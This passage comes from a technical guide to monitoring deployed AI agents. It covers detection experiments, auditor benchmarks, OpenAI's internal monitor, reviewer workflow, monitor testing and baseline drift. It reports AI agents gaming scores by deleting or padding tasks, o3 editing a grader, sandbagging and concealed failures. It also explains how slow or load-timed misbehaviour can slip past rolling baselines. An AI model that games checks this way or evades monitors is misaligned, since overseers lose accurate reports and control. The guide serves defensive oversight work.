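| History | The same user or team exports the data every quarter | The account has never done so, or has just started using a new device |
| Pattern | One continuous run | Different parts of the catalogue in separate sessions or accounts, each just under a limit |
| Destination | The company's own storage | An outside address |
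| Fields | Only those the stated purpose needs | Supplier prices or customer details as well |

No single row is conclusive. Someone who has stolen a manager's password also has the manager's permissions and history, and an employee may use a new device for innocent reasons. Confirmation from the manager through a separate channel, such as a known telephone number, is stronger evidence than anything in the trace.

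The reviewer should also check whether the user or the agent decided to fetch everything. If the user wanted only the first 100 items and the agent retrieved the other 79,900 on its own, the agent has gone beyond its task and the user has done nothing wrong. Blocking the user's account would not fix the problem.

### Honest failure and reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising a measured score without doing the work the score is meant to measure. An agent that makes ordinary mistakes can also score too high, and a monitor that treats every inflated score as cheating will overwhelm its reviewers with false alarms. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, tested whether language models could tell reward hacking from ordinary mistakes.

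In the experiment, an agent had to match each of four required orders with its delivery records. It could see a score, the share of orders on its list that it had marked complete. Two tools made cheating possible. One let the agent remove required orders from the list, and the other let it mark an order complete without matching it to any valid record.

Kezendirane labelled each session by replaying it, undoing any manipulation and recalculating the score. In one example, an agent with six orders handles three correctly and removes the other three from its list, which gives it a score of 100%. Restoring those orders lowers the score to 50%, so the manipulation had raised it. Another agent enters records for all six orders, makes mistakes in three and marks them all complete. It also scores 100%, but there is no manipulation to undo, so the session counts as an honest failure.

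The monitors could receive three views of a session:

- **Report:** the task and the agent's final report.
- **Log:** the report and a complete record of actions and results.
- **State changes:** the log and a list of what each action changed, such as which required orders the agent removed.

One prompt defined manipulation as only the two known tricks, and another defined it as any action that raised the score without real progress. The main test used 60 sessions by a small agent, Llama 3.1 8B, including 14 attempts at manipulation and 35 honest failures.

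| Monitor | Prompt | View | Attempts caught, of 14 | Honest failures flagged, of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Known tricks | Log | 10 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Known tricks | State changes | 13 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Effect on score | State changes | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Known tricks | State changes | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Effect on score | Log | 11 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Effect on score | State changes | 9 | 1 |
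| Two fixed rules | None | Action log | 14 | 1 |

Depending on the prompt, the small model either flagged too much or missed too much. The larger, more capable model raised few false alarms with any prompt. Giving the models more evidence did not reliably help. Adding the list of state changes doubled the small model's false alarms and lowered the larger model's recall.

If the same rates held in the worked case, the small model with the known-tricks prompt and state changes would pass on about 570 of the 1,000 false alarms and 8 of the 9 real cases. Gemini with the effect prompt and state changes would pass on about 30 false alarms and 6 real cases. But Gemini's false-alarm rate is uncertain because it is based on only one false alarm in 35. The 95% interval runs from 1% to 15%, or from about 10 to 150 false alarms a day.

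In another test, the small model with the known-tricks prompt flagged 48% of 162 honest failures and 35% of 113 honest successes. Much of what it flagged was ordinary work, so adding more about honest failure to the prompt might not have solved the problem.

#### A trick the prompts did not name

Kezendirane also tried an exploit that neither the rules nor the prompts mentioned. Suppose an agent has completed two of four required orders, for a score of 50%. If it adds two orders that are not part of the task and completes them, four of the six orders on its list are complete and the score rises to 67%.

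In 25 scripted sessions of this kind, Gemini flagged none under any prompt or view. Of its 100 explanations, 82 mentioned the extra work, but it treated the case as an unfinished task. The small model with the full log flagged all 25 sessions and none of 25 honest failures. However, its explanations were all false, because they described the agent as removing required orders when it had added unnecessary ones.

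A reviewer should therefore use a model's explanation to find the steps to check. In this task, a program could recalculate the score without the suspicious action, which would give better evidence than either model's explanation. Fixed rules remain the best choice for known tricks, since the two rules and Gemini together caught all 14 attempts with one false alarm.

The experiment tested small agents on one artificial task. Its labels describe behaviour, so they can't be used to distinguish deliberate cheating from confusion. A reviewer can often correct the score without knowing which it was, but the distinction matters when deciding whether to trust the agent again.

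In some real sessions, an agent fails at a task without meaning to and then conceals the failure. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* looked for coding agents that gave a false impression of success, and found that this happened in a small share of sessions but added up to many incidents. A reviewer should judge the work and the agent's report of it separately.

### How well AI auditors perform

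Larger tests use records of more capable agents. *MALT* (2025) is a collection of 10,919 agent transcripts, covering 403 software and research tasks, from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. People reviewed 2,690 of the transcripts, and METR used these to test monitors. The two main kinds of misbehaviour were reward hacking and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

The best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the misbehaving runs at a false positive rate of 5%. Seeing the agent's written reasoning helped greatly with sandbagging but made little difference with reward hacking. METR suggests that a hack has to appear in the agent's code or other output, whereas a plan to underperform may appear only in its reasoning.

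In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated METR's tests with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At the same false positive rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. In one case that every model recognised, OpenAI's o3 had edited a shared function so that the official grader would accept every answer.

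These rates are close to the 90% and 5% assumed for the second stage in the worked case, but they come from a different population. A detector had not already picked out METR's harmless runs as suspicious, so the false positive rate could be higher on flagged sessions. The sandbagging examples are also artificial. METR told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform and then had another model remove mentions of that instruction from Claude's reasoning. METR warns that many of these examples are obvious and that real attempts could be subtler.

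An auditor with a 5% false positive rate, used alone on all 100,000 sessions, would raise about 5,000 false alarms and catch at most 10 real cases. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news item apparently about the same study, reports 3,000 false alarms to 2,000 real catches, and a recall of 98% for reward hacking. With that recall and a 5% false positive rate, about 3% of sessions would have to contain misbehaviour to produce this ratio, which is 300 times the share in the worked case.

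Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors are useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but unsuitable where nearly every case must be caught. The estimate uses the share of sessions flagged, q, the recall r and the false positive rate f:

base rate = (q − f) / (r − f)

If an auditor with 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate flags 7% of sessions, about 2.2% of sessions contain misbehaviour. This way of estimating the base rate works poorly when misbehaviour is rare, because a small error in the assumed false positive rate can be larger than the base rate itself. If the true false positive rate were 5.1% instead of 5%, the estimate would be about 0.1 percentage points too high, which is roughly ten times a base rate of 0.01%.

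Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to label the logs. A monitor should treat a refusal as an unreviewed session, because counting it as harmless would let some of the most alarming records through. Long sessions can also cost far more to review than the 10 cents assumed above. Hall and Thompson report that METR spent about $400,000 on AI analysis when it investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face. The evidence included about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and a large message board. METR found that the model it used, GPT-5.6 Sol, often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

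### OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. It applies a strong model to nearly all sessions instead of filtering them with a cheap detector first. The monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking at the time, reads the whole conversation, including the agent's tool calls and written reasoning. This avoids missing cases at a filtering stage, but it costs more per session.

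The monitor covers about 99.9% of internal coding traffic and reviews sessions about 30 minutes after they end, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026). METR later tested the system from outside and found that coverage can fail, as Kezendirane notes.

SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the monitor examined tens of millions of trajectories in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, which OpenAI's safety and security teams reviewed. Many of the alerts came from staff deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming.

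About 1,000 alerts in five months is roughly seven a day. As with Salesforce's monitor, it is hard to judge precision from this low number without knowing what share of alerts reviewers confirmed. The deliberate tests make this even harder, because a flagged test is a correct alert but isn't evidence of how often alerts from ordinary work are correct.

The counts are even less informative about recall. Nobody knows how many of the unflagged trajectories contained misbehaviour, and the number of deliberate tests that triggered no alert is also missing. The absence of top-severity alerts could mean that no behaviour that severe occurred or that the monitor missed it.

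OpenAI reports that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. That is encouraging, but employees report only what they happen to notice. Even if their reports were a random sample, 20 reports with no misses would still be consistent with a miss rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence.

Anthropic staff read about thirty summaries a week from a layered monitoring system, according to Help Net Security. Summaries save time, but reviewers depend on what the summarising model includes.

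### What a human reviewer needs to see

Human reviewers can still make the wrong decision. MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026) describes reviewers who sometimes dismissed automated warnings as false positives and so left flawed environments in use for training models. The warnings concerned training rather than live agents, but alert fatigue could lead to the same mistake in live monitoring.

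The way a case is presented also affects the decision. Help Net Security reports on an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, who argue that a coding agent's own account of its work makes human review less independent, because reviewers tend to accept the stated purpose. Their argument rests on public descriptions of how companies work, with no experiment to measure the effect. Still, changing the order in which a reviewer sees the evidence costs almost nothing. A useful order for the stock agent's contact with a new host would be:

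1. **The request:** who made it, what they asked for and what the agent had permission to do.
2. **The flagged step:** the exact tool call and its result, with the steps just before and after it.
3. **The origin of the action:** the user's message, the operator's instructions or something the agent read.
4. **The context:** the expected value, the observed value, and any outage, release or scheduled job at the time.
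5. **The consequences:** what changed, where data went and whether anyone can reverse it.
6. **Explanations:** the agent's account and the monitor's verdict, each with links to the steps it relies on.

A reviewer who reads the explanations last can form a view first. The reviewer also needs the option to answer "can't tell" and name the missing evidence. Otherwise, they will mark sessions with incomplete records as harmless.

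Reviewing flagged sessions depends on records that the agent can't change. Market Business News' *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* describes an economic model by Joshua Gans and Richard Holden in which an agent can break a rule and try to hide it. More frequent audits deter some violations, but they give the remaining violators a stronger reason to conceal what they do. Occasional random audits can deter every type of agent in the model if the evidence survives attempts to hide it, the agent doesn't know beforehand which actions the audit will cover, and the penalty is large enough. The result is theoretical, and real agents may not respond to penalties in this way. Keeping logs outside the agent's permissions is still sensible, because a reviewer can't judge a session from a record that the agent has edited.

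### Matching the response to the evidence

A reviewer who is 15% sure of misbehaviour should neither ignore the session nor shut down the agent. Four responses cover most cases.

| Response | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Note:** record the finding and let the agent continue | Weak evidence and little possible harm | The stock agent makes one unusual but permitted lookup |
| **Query:** ask the user or the agent's owner | The answer would settle the case, and waiting is safe | A manager's account has requested the whole catalogue |
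| **Pause:** stop further actions while someone investigates | Moderate evidence, or weak evidence of serious harm | The agent has started sending files to a host it has never used |
| **Revoke access:** withdraw the agent's credentials | Strong evidence, or moderate evidence of severe harm that a pause may not stop | The agent is using another account's password to export customer records |

The right level depends on costs as well as confidence. Suppose a response costs D when the session is harmless and prevents harm worth H when it is not. With a probability p of misbehaviour, the response is worthwhile when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × D, or:

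p > D / (D + H)

If an unnecessary pause costs $200 and a justified one prevents $4,000 of harm, pausing is worthwhile when the chance that the alert is real exceeds about 5%. If revoking access as well causes another $5,000 of disruption when the alert is false and prevents another $10,000 of harm when it is real, revocation is worthwhile only above 33%. An average alert in the worked case has a 14% chance of being real after both stages, which is enough to justify a pause but not revocation. Some alerts are much more convincing than the average, so the reviewer should use the evidence in the particular case where possible.

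A query should go to a person through a channel that the agent doesn't control. Replying in the same chat is also unsafe if the user's account may have been stolen. Asking the agent why it acted may produce a useful lead, but its answer needs to be checked.

Pausing needs some care because an agent may be halfway through a change, for example with an order cancelled and its replacement not yet placed. The program around the model should stop before the next tool call and keep the session's state, and the team should then finish or reverse the change. If the pause only makes tool calls fail, the agent may treat the failures as a fault and look for another route. Any helpers the agent has started need to stop too.

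Cutting off an agent has to include revoking the access tokens it already holds, as well as its password. Revoking a shared account stops every agent that uses it, which is another reason to give each agent its own credentials.

A session has often ended before anyone can pause it. The stock agent finishes a session in 5.3 seconds, and at 2,000 sessions a day it would complete about 40 more in the 30 minutes before a review arrived. The team can still pause new sessions, reverse the damage and withdraw access. A rule should hold quick actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, until someone approves them. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that faster review could eventually let OpenAI's monitor check actions before they happen.

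An operator should also name the people who may pause an agent, revoke its access and restore it, and make sure that one of them is on duty whenever the agent runs. According to Help Net Security, public documents from leading AI developers name a role that can approve temporary use of a model before an audit is complete, but no role that can withdraw that approval. An automatic pause can cover the minutes before the person on duty responds, if the team has agreed in advance which alerts justify it.

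## Testing the monitor and keeping it accurate

A monitor that adjusts for context may filter out misbehaviour along with the effects of context, or gradually start to classify misbehaviour as normal. Both failures reduce the number of alerts, which looks like an improvement, so a team needs tests that don't rely on the alert count. There is little official guidance. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, reported repeated calls for advice on how to monitor AI systems after deployment.

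### Replaying past sessions in time order

The easiest test feeds stored sessions to the monitor as if they were arriving live. The monitor scores each session using only the records that existed when it took place, then adds the session to its history. Müller points out that the usual benchmarks let a detector fit the whole series before scoring any of it, so the baseline for a Monday in March includes data from April. Benchmarks also often use the threshold that gives the best result on the labelled answers, but a team can't know that threshold in live use.

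A replay should also use only the reviewers' verdicts that would have been available at the time. If a verdict takes three days, a replay of 10 March can use only verdicts on sessions up to 7 March. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) account for this delay in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, which tests policies for updating deployed models. They calculate figures that depend on labels only up to the latest labelled reading, and all other figures up to the present.

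Context data can also leak information from the future into a replay. If a supplier announced an outage two hours after it began, the replay shouldn't include the announcement in the monitor's data for those two hours.

### A two-by-two test of context

Past records rarely contain enough confirmed misbehaviour to measure the monitor's recall, so the team has to create some. It runs the agent in a test environment with and without scripted misbehaviour, and repeats each case with and without a disturbance such as heavy load. The load should be real, for example from other test agents querying the same database, because adding a fixed delay to recorded durations would leave out the timeouts and retries that real load causes.

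The table gives an invented result for two versions of a detector.

| Sessions | Without context | With context |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, normal load | 10 false alarms per 1,000 | 10 per 1,000 |
| Harmless, heavy load | 180 false alarms per 1,000 | 15 per 1,000 |
| Misbehaving, normal load | 90 caught per 100 | 90 per 100 |
| Misbehaving, heavy load | 90 caught per 100 | 62 per 100 |

Under heavy load, the adjustment removes 92% of the false alarms, but recall falls from 90% to 62%. This drop barely shows in the overall average. If load is heavy 10% of the time, overall recall falls only from 90% to 87%, while false alarms fall from 27 to 10.5 per 1,000 harmless sessions.

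Whether the adjustment is worthwhile depends on when misbehaviour happens. In the worked example of 100,000 sessions a day, it prevents about 1,650 false alarms a day, which saves $33,000 at $20 per review. If the 10 misbehaving sessions are spread evenly over the day's traffic, the monitor misses an extra 0.28 cases a day, which costs $14,000 at $50,000 per case. If all 10 happen under heavy load, because an attacker picks busy hours or because the copying itself creates the load, the monitor misses an extra 2.8 cases a day, which costs $140,000.

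The two versions also raise different numbers of alerts, so comparing them directly is unfair. The team should raise the threshold of the version without context until it also flags 15 per 1,000 harmless sessions under heavy load. If it then catches fewer than 62 of every 100 misbehaving sessions, context helps at that workload. With only 100 misbehaving sessions tested, a result of 62 has a 95% interval of about 52 to 71, so a small difference could be due to chance.

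The planted misbehaviour should range from blatant to subtle. Witulska, Barszcz and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of a detector on simulated compressor vibrations, one of which accounted for how readings normally vary over the machine's cycle. In the most extreme case, this adjustment raised precision from 9% to 97% without losing any real anomalies. But the planted spikes were 1.5 to 12 times the usual upper limit of normal readings, so the adjustment was unlikely to hide them. A test of the stock agent's monitor should include a session in which the agent copies 50 extra rows as well as one in which it copies the whole table.

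### Figures to report

An F1 score, such as LatencyPrism's 0.98, doesn't tell a team how many alerts it will face or how the monitor performs on a busy afternoon. A test report should give:

- **Alerts per day**, including the worst days. An average of 50 is no help if 400 arrive at once.
- **Precision within the alert budget**, meaning the share of real cases among the alerts that reviewers would open, calculated at a realistic base rate.
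- **Recall** at the same threshold, for each kind of planted misbehaviour.
- **Delay** from the first harmful action to the moment an alert reaches a reviewer. Delay covers only the cases the monitor caught, so it belongs next to recall.
- **Error rates by context**, such as load, task type and agent version, with the number of sessions behind each rate.

According to Müller, several popular accuracy measures ignore detection delay. This matters most when readings are infrequent. With daily data, a detector that needs three more readings to confirm an anomaly gives an attacker three more days.

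### The rule of three

A monitor that raises no alarm on 1,000 harmless sessions may still raise far too many in live use. If its false positive rate is f, the chance of seeing no alarm in n independent harmless sessions is (1 − f)ⁿ. The largest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing this result is approximately:

f = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

Under the rule of three, if a monitor raises no alarms in n harmless sessions, a team can be 95% confident that its false positive rate is below 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% therefore takes about 30,000 harmless sessions without an alarm, or 15 days for an agent with 2,000 sessions a day. If one alarm occurs, the bound becomes 4.7/n and the team needs about 47,000 sessions.

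To pass reliably, a monitor needs a true alarm rate well below the target. At exactly 0.01%, it would have a 95% chance of raising at least one alarm in 30,000 sessions. At a tenth of that rate, the chance would still be 26%.

The formula applies separately to each context. If 10% of sessions run under heavy load, the team needs 300,000 sessions, or 150 days of the agent's work, to make the same claim about heavy load. The team also can't reuse the sessions it chose the threshold on, because it fitted the threshold to them. Sessions from a single fortnight share the same users and software and may not include a stock count, so 30,000 of them are less informative than the formula assumes.

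### Checking sessions that the monitor did not flag

Müller notes that reviewers normally see only flagged sessions, so they label false alarms but never missed cases. A detector that learns from these verdicts can improve at dropping false alerts, but not at catching the cases it missed. Planted cases help only with the kinds of misbehaviour that someone thought to plant. IT Brief Australia reports that OpenAI can't yet confidently measure false negative rates on open-ended real traffic without more targeted tests and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the system fail.

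Random checks of unflagged sessions give an estimate that doesn't depend on anyone's list of threats:

missed cases = unflagged sessions × (cases found / sessions checked)

Suppose the monitor leaves 99,000 sessions a day unflagged. A reviewer who uses 5 of the 50 daily reviews to check randomly chosen unflagged sessions will read 600 of them in four months. If 3 of those contain misbehaviour, the monitor misses about 495 cases a day, with a 95% interval of roughly 100 to 1,450. The interval is wide, but even 100 missed cases a day would be a serious problem.

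A sample in which the reviewer finds no misbehaviour is less informative. By the rule of three, fewer than 0.5% of unflagged sessions then contain misbehaviour, which still allows 495 missed cases a day. In the worked case, only 1 of the 99,000 unflagged sessions contains misbehaviour, and the reviewer would almost certainly not pick it. Random checks are therefore good at finding misbehaviour that is common but looks normal, such as a shortcut that agents take in 1% of sessions, but can easily miss rare thefts.

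The team can improve its chances of finding missed cases by checking more of the sessions that scored just below the threshold, and weighting the results. If it reads 100 of the 1,000 highest-scoring unflagged sessions and finds 2 cases, each represents 10 sessions, so the estimate for that group is 20 cases. If it also reads 100 of the other 98,000 sessions, one case found there would represent 980. The team still needs to check this larger group because it contains the cases to which the detector gives low scores.

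The random sessions should go into the ordinary queue unmarked, along with some planted cases. If the random sessions are marked, reviewers may read them less carefully than real alerts. The planted cases also show how often reviewers miss a problem. If reviewers recognise only 80% of the planted cases, the team should divide its estimate of the cases the monitor missed by 0.8.

### EDF: from benchmarks to live forecasts

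A detector with good published results may still do badly on an organisation's own data. EDF, France's leading electricity producer, monitors forecasts of the next day's production, each with 48 half-hourly values. *From Benchmarks to Production* (Vautier, Caron and colleagues, 2026) describes TAMIS, the detector EDF uses, which compares each forecast with three years of history. The paper reports a test of TAMIS on 6,931 labelled days, 376 of them anomalous.

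The measure of accuracy was the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR). A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of anomalies in the data, which ranged from 2% to 11% across the datasets.

Given the raw data, the best of three standard detectors scored only 0.23 on the main dataset and 0.07 on a separate set from thermal power stations. Averaging several detectors, which often does well on public benchmarks, scored 0.15 and 0.03. The choice of features made the largest difference. The best standard detector rose from 0.23 to 0.68 on the main dataset when given 20 features selected for EDF's purposes, such as the largest jump between neighbouring values. TAMIS reached 0.84 with these features.

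One feature is the number of missing values. Up to 28% of the labelled days in a dataset had gaps, whereas benchmark data has usually been cleaned. At EDF, a gap can be a sign of trouble, as it can in an agent's logs.

Vautier and colleagues then trained TAMIS on the main dataset alone and applied it to the thermal set. AUC-PR fell by about 34% for TAMIS, and by 53% when they used only ASHES, one of the two detectors that TAMIS combines. They conclude that combining detectors makes the system more robust to new data.

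The figures are weak evidence for that conclusion. The thermal set contains only 12 anomalies, so a few cases can change the result substantially. Anomalies are also rarer there, which lowers AUC-PR even for a detector that works equally well. TAMIS scored 0.56 on the thermal data in the main test, which trained on every labelled day except the one being tested. A 34% fall from 0.84 leaves nearly the same score, 0.55, so much of the decline may come from harder data rather than from the transfer. The 53% fall for ASHES is also odd, because it would leave a score of about 0.37, higher than the 0.23 ASHES scored on the same data in the main test.

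The lessons from live use are easier to apply to agents. Most false positives came from events unlike anything in the training data. EDF's experts receive a short daily report ranking the most abnormal forecasts, and they told the researchers that the report made triage more efficient. When a new production unit has no labelled history, EDF starts with a general model and uses the experts' verdicts on the reported forecasts to retrain it. The experts judge only the forecasts in the report, so a team that copies this arrangement to monitor agents should add some randomly chosen sessions to its report.

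### Silent failures, including the monitor's own

A monitor can also stop working without anyone noticing. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, analysed 22 silent failures that occurred over eight weeks in one agent system, a personal assistant with about 40 scheduled jobs. In each case, every automatic indicator showed the system as healthy. The failures went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days.

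| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks of the live environment | 1, plus 6 smaller events | A command that worked on the development machine didn't exist on the live one |
| Wrong design assumptions | 4 | A program looked for a file in three wrong places and ran without its filter for five days |
| Swallowed or diluted errors | 5 | A supplier's quota ran out, but the operator saw only "bad gateway" |
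| Fabrication | 4 | Error messages reached a language model as input, and it wrote a report on a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that it had invented |
| Omitted steps and blind diagnostic tools | 8 | A finished job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

People found about 70% of the silent failures by reading what the system sent to its user and noticing, for example, that a digest looked shallow. The system's 4,286 unit tests found almost none, partly because an error that a test caught never became a silent failure and so was not counted. Wu now spends half an hour a week reading the output as a user would.

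Several of the failures were in the monitoring itself:

- **Empty checks.** For months, 67 checks ran no code, because the code was in a field that the program didn't read. All of them reported a pass.
- **Uncounted crashes.** A summary counted the checks that failed but not the ones that crashed, and so reported that all was well.
- **A dead watchdog.** The program that watched the system crashed and stayed down for seven days, because nothing watched it.
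- **Blocked diagnostic tools.** While a backup failed for 60 days, the operating system was denying the diagnostic tools access. They returned empty results, which the operators' records listed as normal.
- **Muted alarms.** During a nine-hour outage, a quiet-hours filter muted both alert channels, including the one meant for emergencies.

Wu found the empty checks by sabotage, deliberately causing the fault each check should detect and seeing whether the check reported it. An agent monitor needs the same kind of test from end to end. Once a day, a harmless test session could perform an action that must cause an alert, such as contacting a host reserved for the purpose. If the alert doesn't reach the reviewers' queue within the expected time, a separate system should notify the team through a channel that doesn't depend on the monitor. The test adds one alert a day, which the team has to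 leave out of its precision figures.

Such tests mainly stop old failures from returning. Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the checks already in place would have fully caught none of them. In 13 of the 15 cases, the checks added afterwards would have blocked at least half of the failures of the same class.

The study covers one system. Its author classified the incidents with the AI assistant that helps run that system, without independent reviewers. The study also omits failures that nobody has discovered. The percentages may not apply elsewhere, but any monitor can have an empty check or a watchdog that has stopped running.

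### Updating the baseline

Even a monitor that works as designed becomes less accurate as agents and users change. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* warns that a monitor whose baseline is fixed at deployment will eventually flag every day as anomalous. It recommends a rolling baseline, which the monitor recalculates from recent data. That data can cover a week for agents under active development and a month or longer for stable ones.

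Not every change calls for a new baseline. AWS distinguishes three kinds of drift, which call for different responses from the stock agent's operators:

- **Data drift** is a change in the inputs, such as a move to monthly forecasts, and calls for a new baseline.
- **Concept drift** is a change in the right response to the same input. A new contract alters the correct reorder quantity, and the team has to update the agent's instructions and tests.
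- **Performance drift** is a decline in the quality of the output. The agent needs repair, and a new baseline would only hide the problem.

Misbehaviour can look like any of these. Park, Chiang and Milani (2025) point out in *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* that a recurring anomaly resembles the start of a new normal pattern, and that neural networks trained to forecast a metric can unintentionally adapt to it.

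#### How a rolling baseline absorbs slow misbehaviour

Suppose an agent opens an average of 1,000 customer records a day, with a standard deviation of 50. It begins to copy a few extra records, and the daily total rises by 5 every day. The monitor compares each day with the previous 30, whose average is 15.5 days old. Once the window contains only days from the period of growth, the expected value is always 15.5 × 5, or about 78, records too low. The rise also widens the standard deviation within the window, to about 66. The average score is therefore:

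z = 78 / 66 ≈ 1.2

The score stays at that level for as long as the copying continues. After 180 days the agent opens 1,900 records a day and has copied about 81,000 in total. With a three-sigma limit, random variation would cause one or two alerts in that time, and a reviewer who opened one would see a day much like the day before. A cumulative-sum chart of the scores would probably signal, because the scores stay above zero for months, but a slower rise would be hard to distinguish from chance.

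A sudden change can also be absorbed into the baseline. With a one-week window, this happens if nobody reviews the jump within a week, and the alerts then stop even though the misbehaviour continues. Keeping flagged sessions out of the baseline until someone has cleared them prevents this, but it doesn't help with the slow rise, because that triggers hardly any alerts.

#### Keeping a fixed reference set

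The best protection against slow absorption is a second comparison, against fixed data. The team stores sessions that people have reviewed and found harmless in a place the agent can't write to. These sessions cover the main tasks and load conditions. Against the original mean of 1,000 and standard deviation of 50, the rising total reaches a score of 3 after 30 days and 18 after 180.

Harmless growth will also make the agent's behaviour differ from the reference set, so this comparison shouldn't raise daily alerts. A monthly report of the metrics that have changed most is enough, and someone then has to explain each change. If the wholesaler has 90% more customers, 1,900 records a day may be reasonable. When reviewers accept a change, they should save a new dated version of the set and keep the old one, so that a series of small approvals doesn't add up to a large unexamined change.

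The reference set can't help the team detect misbehaviour that was already present when they collected the set and that the reviewers missed. The team can also store a fixed set of requests and send them to the agent every month. If the agent opens more records for the same requests, the cause can't be a change in what users ask for.

The team also rescores stored examples of misbehaviour after every baseline update, before putting the update into use. If a theft that used to score 6 now scores 2, the new baseline includes behaviour it shouldn't.

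#### Patterns that come and go

A rolling window also discards old behaviour, so with a one-month window the quarterly stock count looks new every time. Park and colleagues describe the same problem in rainfall records from Wabush, in Canada, where a pattern that is common every summer is rare over the whole record, and detectors wrongly flag it as an anomaly. Their method, AnDri, stores normal patterns instead of overwriting them, and keeps each one active only while it occurs often enough. AnDri can also add new patterns by itself. This is risky with agents, because an agent could repeat a bad action until it is added as normal, so a person should approve each addition.

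#### Changes of regime and new releases

Some changes are too large for gradual updating. When a process enters a new regime, with a lasting shift in its normal readings, the old baseline causes constant false alarms. Witulska and colleagues recommend a separate mechanism to detect such changes. When it detects one, the system stops flagging anomalies until it has retrained on data from the new regime. An operator who knows about the change in advance can schedule the retraining.

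Suspending every decision may be acceptable for a compressor, but for agents it has the same weaknesses as suppressing alerts, since a large enough theft could trigger the suspension. An agent monitor should keep running its fixed rules and its comparison with similar agents in the meantime. It should also confirm the cause of the change before it learns from the new data.

Retraining can make a detector worse if the new data is corrupt. Sadeghian and colleagues propose a cautious policy that retrains a model only if a detector signals drift, enough labels are available and the model's performance has measurably declined. If these conditions aren't met, the system alerts a person instead. A retrained model has to pass a two-stage trial before it replaces the old one. If it fails, the system returns to the old model.

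The results on 13 data streams were mixed. When retraining took few resources, policies that retrained often did better, and dropping the trial improved the outcome on 11 of the streams. When retraining took more, the cautious policy beat three simpler ones on four streams. These tests treated every prediction error as equally serious, and no adversary was trying to influence the training data. If a monitor's baseline includes theft as normal behaviour, the monitor will keep missing it, so caution is more useful in a misbehaviour monitor than these results suggest.

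A new model or prompt is the most common change of regime that an operator can plan for. AWS recommends linking anomalies to releases on the monitoring dashboard, which helps to explain an alert but doesn't settle when to reset the baseline. A reasonable procedure is:

1. **Keep the old baseline** under its version number, in case the team withdraws the release.
2. **Run both versions on the same stored requests**, so that differences come from the release and not from users.
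3. **Review a random sample of the new version's sessions.** By the rule of three, 300 sessions without misbehaviour put its share below 1%, with 95% confidence.
4. **Reset only the metrics that the release explains.** A prompt that asks for longer answers justifies a new baseline for output tokens, but not for the number of customer records the agent opens.
5. **Repeat the two-by-two test**, because the adjustment for load may no longer fit the new version.

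Until the new version has enough history, broad fixed limits can cover the metrics that the team has reset.
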